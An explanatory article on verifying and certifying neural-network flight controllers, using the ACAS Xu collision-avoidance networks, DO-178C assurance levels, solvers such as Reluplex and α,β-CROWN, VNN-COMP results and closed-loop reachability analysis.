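# Verification and Validation of Neural-Network Controllers in Safety-Critical Aviation

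## Neural-network flight controllers and the evidence aviation asks for

A neural-network flight controller is a program that steers an aircraft, or advises its pilot or autopilot how to steer, using a mathematical function learned from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Researchers have built such controllers for collision avoidance, stabilization, camera-guided taxiing and air combat. Before one can carry passengers, its maker has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe, but the authorities' software standards predate this way of making software. The work of convincing them is called verification and validation.

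### What a network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. In between lie layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for a whole layer as

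V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The last layer usually skips the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.

A small network shows what ReLUs do. It has one input x, two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that subtracts the second from the first. For x = 3, the hidden values are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they are 0 and 3, and the output is −3. The network always returns its input, but a different hidden node supplies the value on each side of zero. Larger ReLU networks are also linear as long as no ReLU switches between passing its sum and blocking it, so all their complexity comes from the switching.

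Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the desired ones, as measured by a loss function. Engineers normally freeze the weights after training. Networks that keep learning in flight raise further problems, and most work on certification excludes them.

Neural networks can be used at different levels of a flight-control system. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists examples that range from the inner loop, which holds the aircraft's attitude by moving its control surfaces many times a second, to taxiing, camera-based landing and collision avoidance. In camera guidance, the network typically estimates the aircraft's position from an image of the runway, and an ordinary control law does the steering. At a higher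 level, advisory logic chooses a manoeuvre for a pilot or another system to fly. Other agents learn by trial and error in simulation to fly whole manoeuvres, including dogfights. The evidence needed depends on where the network is used, because an advisory network may have five inputs and a camera network many thousands.

### ACAS Xu, the usual test case

Much of the research on proving properties of neural-network controllers uses one example, ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision avoidance systems developed to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. Its horizontal logic uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the bearing to it, its heading relative to one's own aircraft (the "ownship"), the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It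 issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

A computer generated this logic too. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and leads to the next situation with a certain probability, and the computer calculated a score for each advisory in each situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table initially filled hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping fewer situations where the scores vary smoothly reduced it by a factor of 180, but that still left 120 million situations with five scores each, or over 2 GB. Older certified avionics cannot hold that much data, but something under 120 MB would fit.

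So Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. It had around 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Mean squared error, the obvious loss function, did poorly because the best two scores in a situation are often close, so a small error can change the advice. They therefore penalised errors more heavily if the errors lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of any other. Agreement with the table on turning advisories rose from 72–74% to 90–94%.

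The single network took fifty times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. The remedy was to split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of time to loss of vertical separation (nine values) and previous advisory (five values). Those two quantities select the one network that runs at any time, so each network needs only the remaining five inputs. In the set that Katz and colleagues analysed, which became the standard benchmark, each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, giving 300 ReLUs and, by a simple count, 13,305 weights and biases. Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45 nodes and treat the highest score as the best, whereas the lowest score is best in the benchmark networks. This difference can easily cause mistakes when comparing papers.

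In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues measured a probability of near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ for the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. On a simple count, the difference is about twenty encounters, which is too small to call an improvement but suggests that compression did no great harm on average. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%.

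Average agreement between the networks and the lookup tables conceals large differences between advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks, point by point, with tables it describes as the logic used in operation. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of situations where the table returned clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of those where it called for a turn. Some of this gap may not be due to compression, since the two teams evidently worked from different versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues count nearly 90 million situations in each of five tables, a total several times the 120 million that Julian and colleagues report for the whole grid.

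Katz and colleagues call the ACAS Xu networks an early prototype, and the operational logic consists of tables. Finding a flaw in the networks, or proving that they lack one, therefore tells us about a research artefact rather than the operational system. It isn't clear that ACAS Xu needs a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the advisories of all five tables into about 12 MB without approximation, using diagrams that merge repeated patterns of decisions. Their method discards the scores, however, which the system needs when it has to weigh several intruders at once. The 45 networks remain a popular benchmark because they are small and public, and because anyone can understand what it would mean for them to fail.

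### One decision and many

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and describe it by its state, the set of numbers that determines what it will do next. For two aircraft at the same height, their positions and velocities are enough. A feedback controller measures the state, computes a command, and holds that command for a fixed time called the control period. It then measures the state again, which the command has affected.

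The control period of ACAS Xu is one second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe the motion of the ownship between two advisories with three equations:

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = u

Here x and y give the position, v is the constant speed, θ is the heading, and u is the turn rate, which can be −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The intruder follows the same equations with u = 0, so it flies straight. Every second, the program converts the two positions and headings into distance and angles and selects the network that fits the previous advisory and the vertical timing. It then runs that network and applies the advisory with the lowest score. The model assumes that sensors are perfect and that the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. Bak and Tran admit that these are strong assumptions, but a collision avoidance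 system should be safe at least under ideal conditions.

Questions about such a controller can concern open-loop or closed-loop properties. An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the network. For example, Katz and colleagues checked that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. A closed-loop property concerns how the aircraft and controller behave together over time, for example that the ownship never ends up in a near mid-air collision from any starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

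Satisfying an open-loop property does not guarantee safe closed-loop behavior. A network that alternates each second between "strong left" and "strong right" while the intruder is ahead never reports clear of conflict, so it always satisfies the open-loop property, but it flies the aircraft almost straight into the intruder. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each cover the 60,760 feet between them in about thirty seconds. In that time the controller issues about thirty advisories, each of which helps determine which network produces the next. This makes closed-loop properties much harder to verify, and the verification also depends on a plant model, which may be wrong.

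### Verification and validation

In aviation, verification means showing that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements, and any models behind them, are the right ones. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the draft standard for machine learning makes the same distinction. In that draft, validation checks whether the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, and verification checks whether the datasets and the trained model meet them.

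Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, use "verification" more narrowly. For Katz and colleagues, verifying a network means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. In aviation, such a proof would count as one part of verification and no part of validation. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data", which are examples held back from training, to compare and tune models. This third usage has little to do with whether a requirement makes sense.

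A case from ACAS Xu shows why the distinction matters. Katz and colleagues proved for one network that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is always "strong right". Boniol and colleagues tested the same statement on the operational tables and found it false for two of the five, the ones used when the previous advisory was a right turn. It seems more likely that the statement was too broad than that the tables contain an error, because an aircraft already turning right may not need a harder turn. The proof about the network holds either way, but judging whether the property was worth proving takes knowledge of flying that a solver does not have.

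### How conventional airborne software gets its approval

The approval process starts with engineers identifying how a system could fail and classifying each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no effect on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says that catastrophic failure conditions must be "extremely improbable". The European rules for large aeroplanes set a numerical limit, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) gives as an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

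The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour by starting from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 300 million hours, so a failure at the permitted rate would probably never happen in that fleet. This fits the description of an "extremely improbable" failure in other course notes from Sassofia (2024) as one that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

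The severity of the worst failure that a piece of software could cause sets its design assurance level, from A to E. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software-testing tools, tabulates what each level entails under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
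| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | none | 0 |

The rates in the table apply to failure conditions of the whole system, so they do not require Level A code to fail less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software and prescribes rigour instead. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, which recognises the standard for use in the United States, describes its guidance as objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that someone has met them. The idea is that sufficiently disciplined development leaves few dangerous mistakes in the code, though nobody measures how many remain.

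Much of the discipline is tracing. Developers link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, those to particular lines of code, and tests back to the requirements. An inspector can pick a line of code and ask what it is for, or pick a requirement and ask where the program fulfils it.

Coverage analysis then checks the tests themselves. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two steps. The first confirms that every requirement has tests. The second, structural coverage, runs those tests and records which parts of the code they exercise. If a line never runs, either a requirement is missing or the program contains behaviour that nobody specified. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement has run. Level B adds decision coverage, meaning that every branch has gone both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision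 coverage (MC/DC), meaning that the tests show each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a rule that triggers a turn if the intruder is near and closing, or if the pilot presses a button, has three conditions and eight combinations of them, but four well-chosen tests satisfy MC/DC.

All of this works because a programmer puts behaviour into the structure of the code. If the program should treat a special case differently, the code normally has a branch for it, and the coverage report shows whether the tests ever entered that branch.

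### Why tracing and coverage fail on a trained network

The code that runs a network is a short loop that, for each node in each layer, multiplies, adds, and sets negative results to zero. Nearly any input executes every statement in that loop. With 300 ReLUs, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same input also takes the only significant branch both ways. Because that branch has a single condition, this satisfies MC/DC too, and one test gives 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the advisories nonsense but leave the code and its coverage unchanged.

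*DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly picked inputs achieved 100% code coverage for each network it tested but activated at most 34% of the neurons. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) raises two objections to counting neurons instead, or treating each ReLU as a decision. The first is that full coverage in the style of MC/DC is trivial for networks with a smooth activation function such as tanh, which has no branches, and intractable for ReLU networks. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The second objection, which seems to me the deeper one for anyone who cares about requirements, is that nobody can dictate what a neuron stands for, whereas a condition in ordinary code stands for something specific, such as "the intruder is near".

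Tracing works no better. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link the values of trained weights to the functions that a network performs, and a pruning experiment by Julian and colleagues helps explain why. They deleted connections from the large ACAS Xu network a few at a time, smallest weights first, and retrained the rest. With 40% of the connections gone, the advisories had hardly changed. At 60%, the error had doubled, and the changes were spread across the range of encounters. Each weight contributes a little to almost everything the network does, so it can't be traced to a particular function as a line of ordinary code usually can.

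DO-178C has a category for data files that influence a program without altering its code, and a file of network weights appears to fit it. Using this category requires verifying all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They find a workable approach only at Level D, where the objectives for detailed software requirements do not apply and so the tracing problem does not arise. A controller whose failure could bring down an aircraft falls under Level A, the most stringent level, and regulators and industry are still working out rules for machine learning at the higher levels.

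The original ACAS Xu table has some of the same trouble, because its behaviour also depends on hundreds of millions of numbers and the code that looks them up is just as short. But the table is finite. The system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so a tester can check every entry, as Boniol and colleagues did when they compared their compressed version with the original. A network also accepts values between the grid points. Five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and Katz and colleagues point out that a map of advisories drawn from sampled inputs can miss a wrong advisory at an input nobody sampled.

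## Proving properties of the network alone

To rule out a wrong advisory between the sampled inputs, a method has to deal with a whole region of inputs at once. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program then tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where f is the function that the trained network computes. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For ACAS Xu it might contain every encounter with an intruder nearly dead ahead at a certain range of distances. Y would then contain every set of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. This is an open-loop property.

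Most verification programs search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If the program finds one, the engineer can run it through the network to confirm the failure. If the program shows that none can exist, the property holds. Papers label the first outcome SAT (some input satisfies the query) and the second UNSAT. These labels are easy to misread because UNSAT is the result the engineer wants. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

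### A network small enough to check by hand

Take one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that this network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is true. A program must work from the weights alone, and so must a person when the network has 300 ReLUs.

The method that takes the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and each ReLU returns a number in [0, 1]. Their sum therefore lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct, but y ≤ 2 doesn't prove or disprove the claim. The calculation treats the two nodes as independent, but both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

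### Deciding each ReLU: Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, an algorithm Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its limits, simplex corrects it and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It stops when every value is within its limits, or when a value is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can be adjusted to correct it. The second case proves that the system has no solution.

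A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents each one by two variables, one for the sum that goes in and one for the value that comes out. In the example, call them a and p for the first node and b and q for the second:

a = x,  p = ReLU(a),  b = −x,  q = ReLU(b),  y = p + q

A counterexample must satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. The simplex method works with non-strict inequalities, so the query uses y ≥ 1.5, which is slightly harder to refute.

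All values start at zero. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises y to 1.5 and p with it. The linear equations now hold, but p is 1.5 while ReLU(a) is 0. Reluplex tolerates such a mismatch for a while and then repairs it, here by raising a to 1.5. That drags x to 1.5, outside its limits, and pulling x back breaks the ReLU again. After a set number of repairs to the same ReLU (five, in the authors' experiments), the algorithm splits the problem into two cases:

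- The first ReLU is on, so a ≥ 0 and p = a. Then x ≥ 0, the second ReLU receives a number no greater than zero, and q = 0. That leaves y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.
- The first ReLU is off, so a ≤ 0 and p = 0. Then y = q, and q is at most 1 because −x is at most 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.5 as well.

Both cases fail, so no counterexample exists and the claim holds.

The split was avoidable. Since q ≤ 1, an output of 1.5 requires p ≥ 0.5, so the first ReLU must be on. Then x ≥ 0.5, the second ReLU is off, and y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts the output of 1.5. Reluplex tightens limits in this way throughout the search. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. When the program reaches a contradiction, it works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the program immediately drops the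 sixth, seventh and eighth.

Without such shortcuts, a solver may have to work through 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Z3 and CVC4 none.

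Katz and others published Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most general tools of its family because it accepts input regions that are not boxes. For instance, an engineer can require that one input be smaller than twice another.

### Bounding the output with straight lines: CROWN

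Intervals lose the connection between nodes that depend on the same input. CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps much of it by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of two numbers. If the sum z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. When the range doesn't include zero on its inside, the ReLU is simply z or 0 and needs no approximation.

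In the example both nodes have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first node and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel because the lines still refer to the same x, and one pass proves the claim.

In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has one linear expression in the inputs. It needs both upper and lower lines because a negative weight turns one into the other. The slope α can greatly affect how tight the resulting bound is. For example, the network in the opening section, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has a true maximum of 1 on [−1, 1]. The upper line for the first node and the lower line for the second give y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + αx, which is at most 1 + α. This bound is exact for α = 0 and twice the true maximum for α = 1. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient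 ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train a network.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes every property as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. In the example, F(x) = 1.5 − y. The program computes a linear lower bound a·x + b on F and finds the bound's smallest value by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. The property is proved if this value is above zero, and in the example it is 0.5. F may also contain equations of motion, so the same program can check stability conditions for a whole control loop.

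A result below zero is inconclusive, because the property may hold even when the linear bounds are too loose to prove it. Each bound leaves some slack, which accumulates over many layers. CROWN on its own is therefore sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound: α,β-CROWN

Branch and bound makes a loose method complete by applying it to smaller and smaller pieces of the input region. It first bounds the network's output over the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each part, discarding each part where it proves the property.

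In the example, splitting the input range tightens even the interval method's bound, which was y ≤ 2 on the whole range. If the program splits at x = 0, the right half has ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y ≤ 1. By symmetry, y ≤ 1 on the left half too.

A program can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Splitting inputs works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but poorly for an image with thousands of pixels. Splitting on a ReLU leaves a region that is no longer a box, because the condition "this sum is positive" constrains the inputs jointly rather than one at a time. β-CROWN adds that condition to the linear bound with a multiplier β, which it tunes much as α-CROWN tunes the slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques.

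Like Reluplex, α,β-CROWN may have to try both states of a ReLU. For each resulting subproblem, Reluplex runs a long sequence of simplex corrections, whereas α,β-CROWN propagates bounds, mostly using matrix multiplications that graphics processors can do in bulk. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Reluplex became well known because Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The times below are totals over all the networks listed, converted to hours.

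| Property | Claim | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Similar encounters: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and closing: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
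| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying the same way but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left again | 1 | False | 11.1 |
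| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Distant intruder, another network and region: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Excluding timeouts, this comes to about ten days of computing. Networks with the same layout could differ greatly in how hard they were to verify, and the table does not explain why the solver timed out on property 7 but finished property 8 in half a day.

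The counterexamples from the 35 failures of property 2 showed that the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

### Where solvers stand in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared solvers every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

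The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 questions, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The time limit is 116 seconds per question. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on property 1, counting only the networks it could settle. PyRAT took less than three seconds, not counting start-up, on each of the first 45 questions, which are evidently property 1 on the 45 networks. Part of that speed-up comes from better hardware.

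Two weaker entries help separate the techniques' contributions. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool, searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85. The tools differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that with five inputs, splitting matters more than tight linear bounds, although the leading tools use both.

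α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94%. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and the time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per question. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers penalised none of its answers, though even established tools sometimes give wrong ones.

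The 94% doesn't predict how often a solver will settle new questions about new networks, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the questions, and many deliberately remove easy ones. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 18 questions about the image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions let only one pixel vary. It solved only 123 of 200 questions about two image networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The proposers had already removed every question about those two networks that a simple relative of CROWN could prove.

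### What NP-completeness means in practice

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer. Whether a property has a counterexample is one such question, because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running it through the network. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others.

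The standard way to prove this is to disguise a known hard problem as the new one. The known problem here is 3-SAT: given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", can one choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds? To turn it into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. The node

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

returns 0 if at least one of the three alternatives is true and 1 if all are false, so one node can check one clause. Setting every input to one half would satisfy all clauses without answering anything. Two more nodes per variable prevent this. ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), for example, is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier could quickly decide whether any input makes all these terms zero, it would solve 3-SAT quickly too. Nobody has found a method that does so for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

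For aviation, this means that no complete solver is guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time. Some networks and properties will probably always take too long, and a developer can't infer from nine quick proofs that the tenth will be quick. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, make the stronger claim that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size, which in practice limits it to bounded regions of the input space. That seems fair as a description of the worst case and of the 2017 program.

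A particular network may still be possible to verify, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances of each size, and a network trained to give sensible advice needn't be one of them. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas encoded as network verification questions, with up to 100 variables and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Four tools solved all 100 questions, given roughly 100 seconds for each. Dedicated 3-SAT programs solve random formulas of that size easily, so the result is modest, but the tools could not have achieved it by trying every assignment.

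The amount of computation needed depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided over the region being checked. In a small region, most of them are either on throughout or off throughout. Another VNN-COMP benchmark takes existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites them to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. Bright, a tool that solved 96% of the ordinary ACAS Xu questions, solved only 68% of this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all of it. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, which a designer can control to some extent. An incomplete method such as plain CROWN avoids this problem but sometimes returns no answer.

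### A gliding drone with eleven ReLUs

ACAS Xu suits these tools because it has few inputs, its input regions are boxes, and its output is a choice from a short list. Kessler and colleagues studied a less convenient controller. It steers a simulated glider a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, by shifting the glider's centre of mass. Gliders of this kind might one day carry weather or pollution sensors. Every half second, a neural network takes six state variables as input and sets the shift to keep the glider on a straight descending line. The network has hidden layers of six, four and one nodes, with eleven ReLUs in all, and was trained to imitate a conventional controller.

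The authors wanted to prove that from any starting state, after some time t*, the glider stays within a small distance y* of the line for good:

|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y*  for all t ≥ t*

where x₅ is the horizontal and x₆ the vertical position. No available tool could take this on. Marabou doesn't handle differential equations, and CORA, a tool that computes where a system can go, covers only a limited time. So they broke the requirement into pieces. For Marabou, which they used through a specification language called Vehicle, they wrote five properties of the network alone:

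1. If the glider is more than y* above the line, the network commands it to pitch down.
2. If it is more than y* below the line, the network commands it to pitch up.
3. If it is within y* of the line and its pitch angle is moderate, the command is moderate too.
4. If it is just above the line but moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network commands it to pitch up.
5. A small change in the inputs around any training example changes the command only slightly.

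Properties 1 and 2 relate two inputs to each other, since "above the line" means x₆ ≥ −x₅ + y*. This region is not a box, so checking these properties required a tool as general as Marabou.

They then looked for the smallest y* at which each proof succeeded. For property 1, this was 46 with ordinary training. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case disturbances to the examples, lowered it to 30, and training directly for the property lowered it to 27. For property 2, it was 42 with every training method. The horizontal positions in the data range only from about 0.5 to 42, so a band of that width covers nearly the whole flight. Kessler and colleagues call the result useless for real applications. Property 3 failed and property 4 held for every y* they tried.

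Property 5 was meant to bound the change in output in proportion to the change in input, but it had to be weakened to a fixed tolerance. Marabou and Vehicle also did not support comparing two outputs of the same network, so the property was checked on a double network containing two copies. With a tolerance of 0.01, the property held for disturbances of up to 0.001 at 17.0% of the training examples with ordinary training and 23.9% with adversarial training. Some queries timed out.

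Timeouts on a network this small are surprising. Eleven ReLUs have only 2,048 on-off patterns, and even the double network has about four million, most of which can't occur near a single example. The paper reports unresolved issues with the solver, so the timeouts probably came from the software rather than the mathematics. Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The specification format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 allows linear relations between inputs and several evaluations of one network in the same property.

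CORA checked a limited version of the original requirement, that the glider be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. It verified this for the adversarially trained network but not for the ordinary one. The starting height could vary from 1.43 to 4.29, and the other five state variables each started at a single fixed value. When the starting state could vary more than this, the computed region grew uncontrollably. Even with simplified aerodynamics and the range of heights divided into slices, some runs took more than eight hours.

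The adversarially trained network thus had a guarantee of 30 in one analysis and 2 in the other. The figures don't conflict, because the analyses checked different things. Marabou checked only which way the network would steer, for every combination of inputs within the range of the training data, including many that the glider might never reach. CORA determined where the glider would go from a narrow range of starting points.

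### What a proof about the network establishes

When a sound solver proves an open-loop property, the property holds for every input in X, including inputs no tester would think to try. However, the proof is about the network as a mathematical function. The software on board could still violate the property if rounding errors change its outputs or a bug in the solver makes the proof invalid. The proof also covers only the inputs in X and the behaviour the property specifies.

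The ten ACAS Xu properties leave most of the table's advice unchecked. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that used the table itself as the specification. The project divided part of the input space, with both speeds fixed and no time left before loss of vertical separation, into 304,000 small boxes. For each box, solvers tried to prove that the network could only give advisories consistent with the table. A fast bounding method ran first, and Reluplex and a similar solver handled the boxes it left undecided. Where the proof failed, the system kept the table's entries and consulted them before the network. This approach covers far more than ten hand-written properties, but it requires a table to compare with and carries over any mistakes the table contains.

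Neither approach shows that the aircraft will miss each other. Property 3 is often paraphrased as "the network commands a turn when the intruder is dead ahead". Its formal definition covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead on a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. The two aircraft close at no less than 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than one second, before the next advisory is due. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter the property covers ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises.

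The proof is still useful because a network that output "clear of conflict" in that position would have a gross defect. Determining whether the aircraft should ever have reached that position requires closed-loop analysis.

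## Computing where the aircraft can go within a fixed time

Closed-loop analysis has to follow the aircraft from one decision of the network to the next. A simulation does this for one starting state, while forward reachability does it for a set of starting states at once by computing where the aircraft could be after each control period, up to a time limit. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so programs use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

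The computation is a loop. It starts with a set X₀ of states, and for each control period k it does the following:

1. Bound the network's commands over every state in X_k, for example with CROWN's linear bounds.
2. Push X_k and those commands through the aircraft's equations of motion for one control period. The result is X_{k+1}. A thorough tool also computes a set that covers every moment in between.
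3. Check whether these sets touch the unsafe region.
4. Return to the first step with X_{k+1}.

If no set touches the unsafe region before the time limit, the aircraft stays safe until then if it starts from any state in X₀. If one does, either the controller can fail or the over-approximation is too loose, and the loop alone can't determine which.

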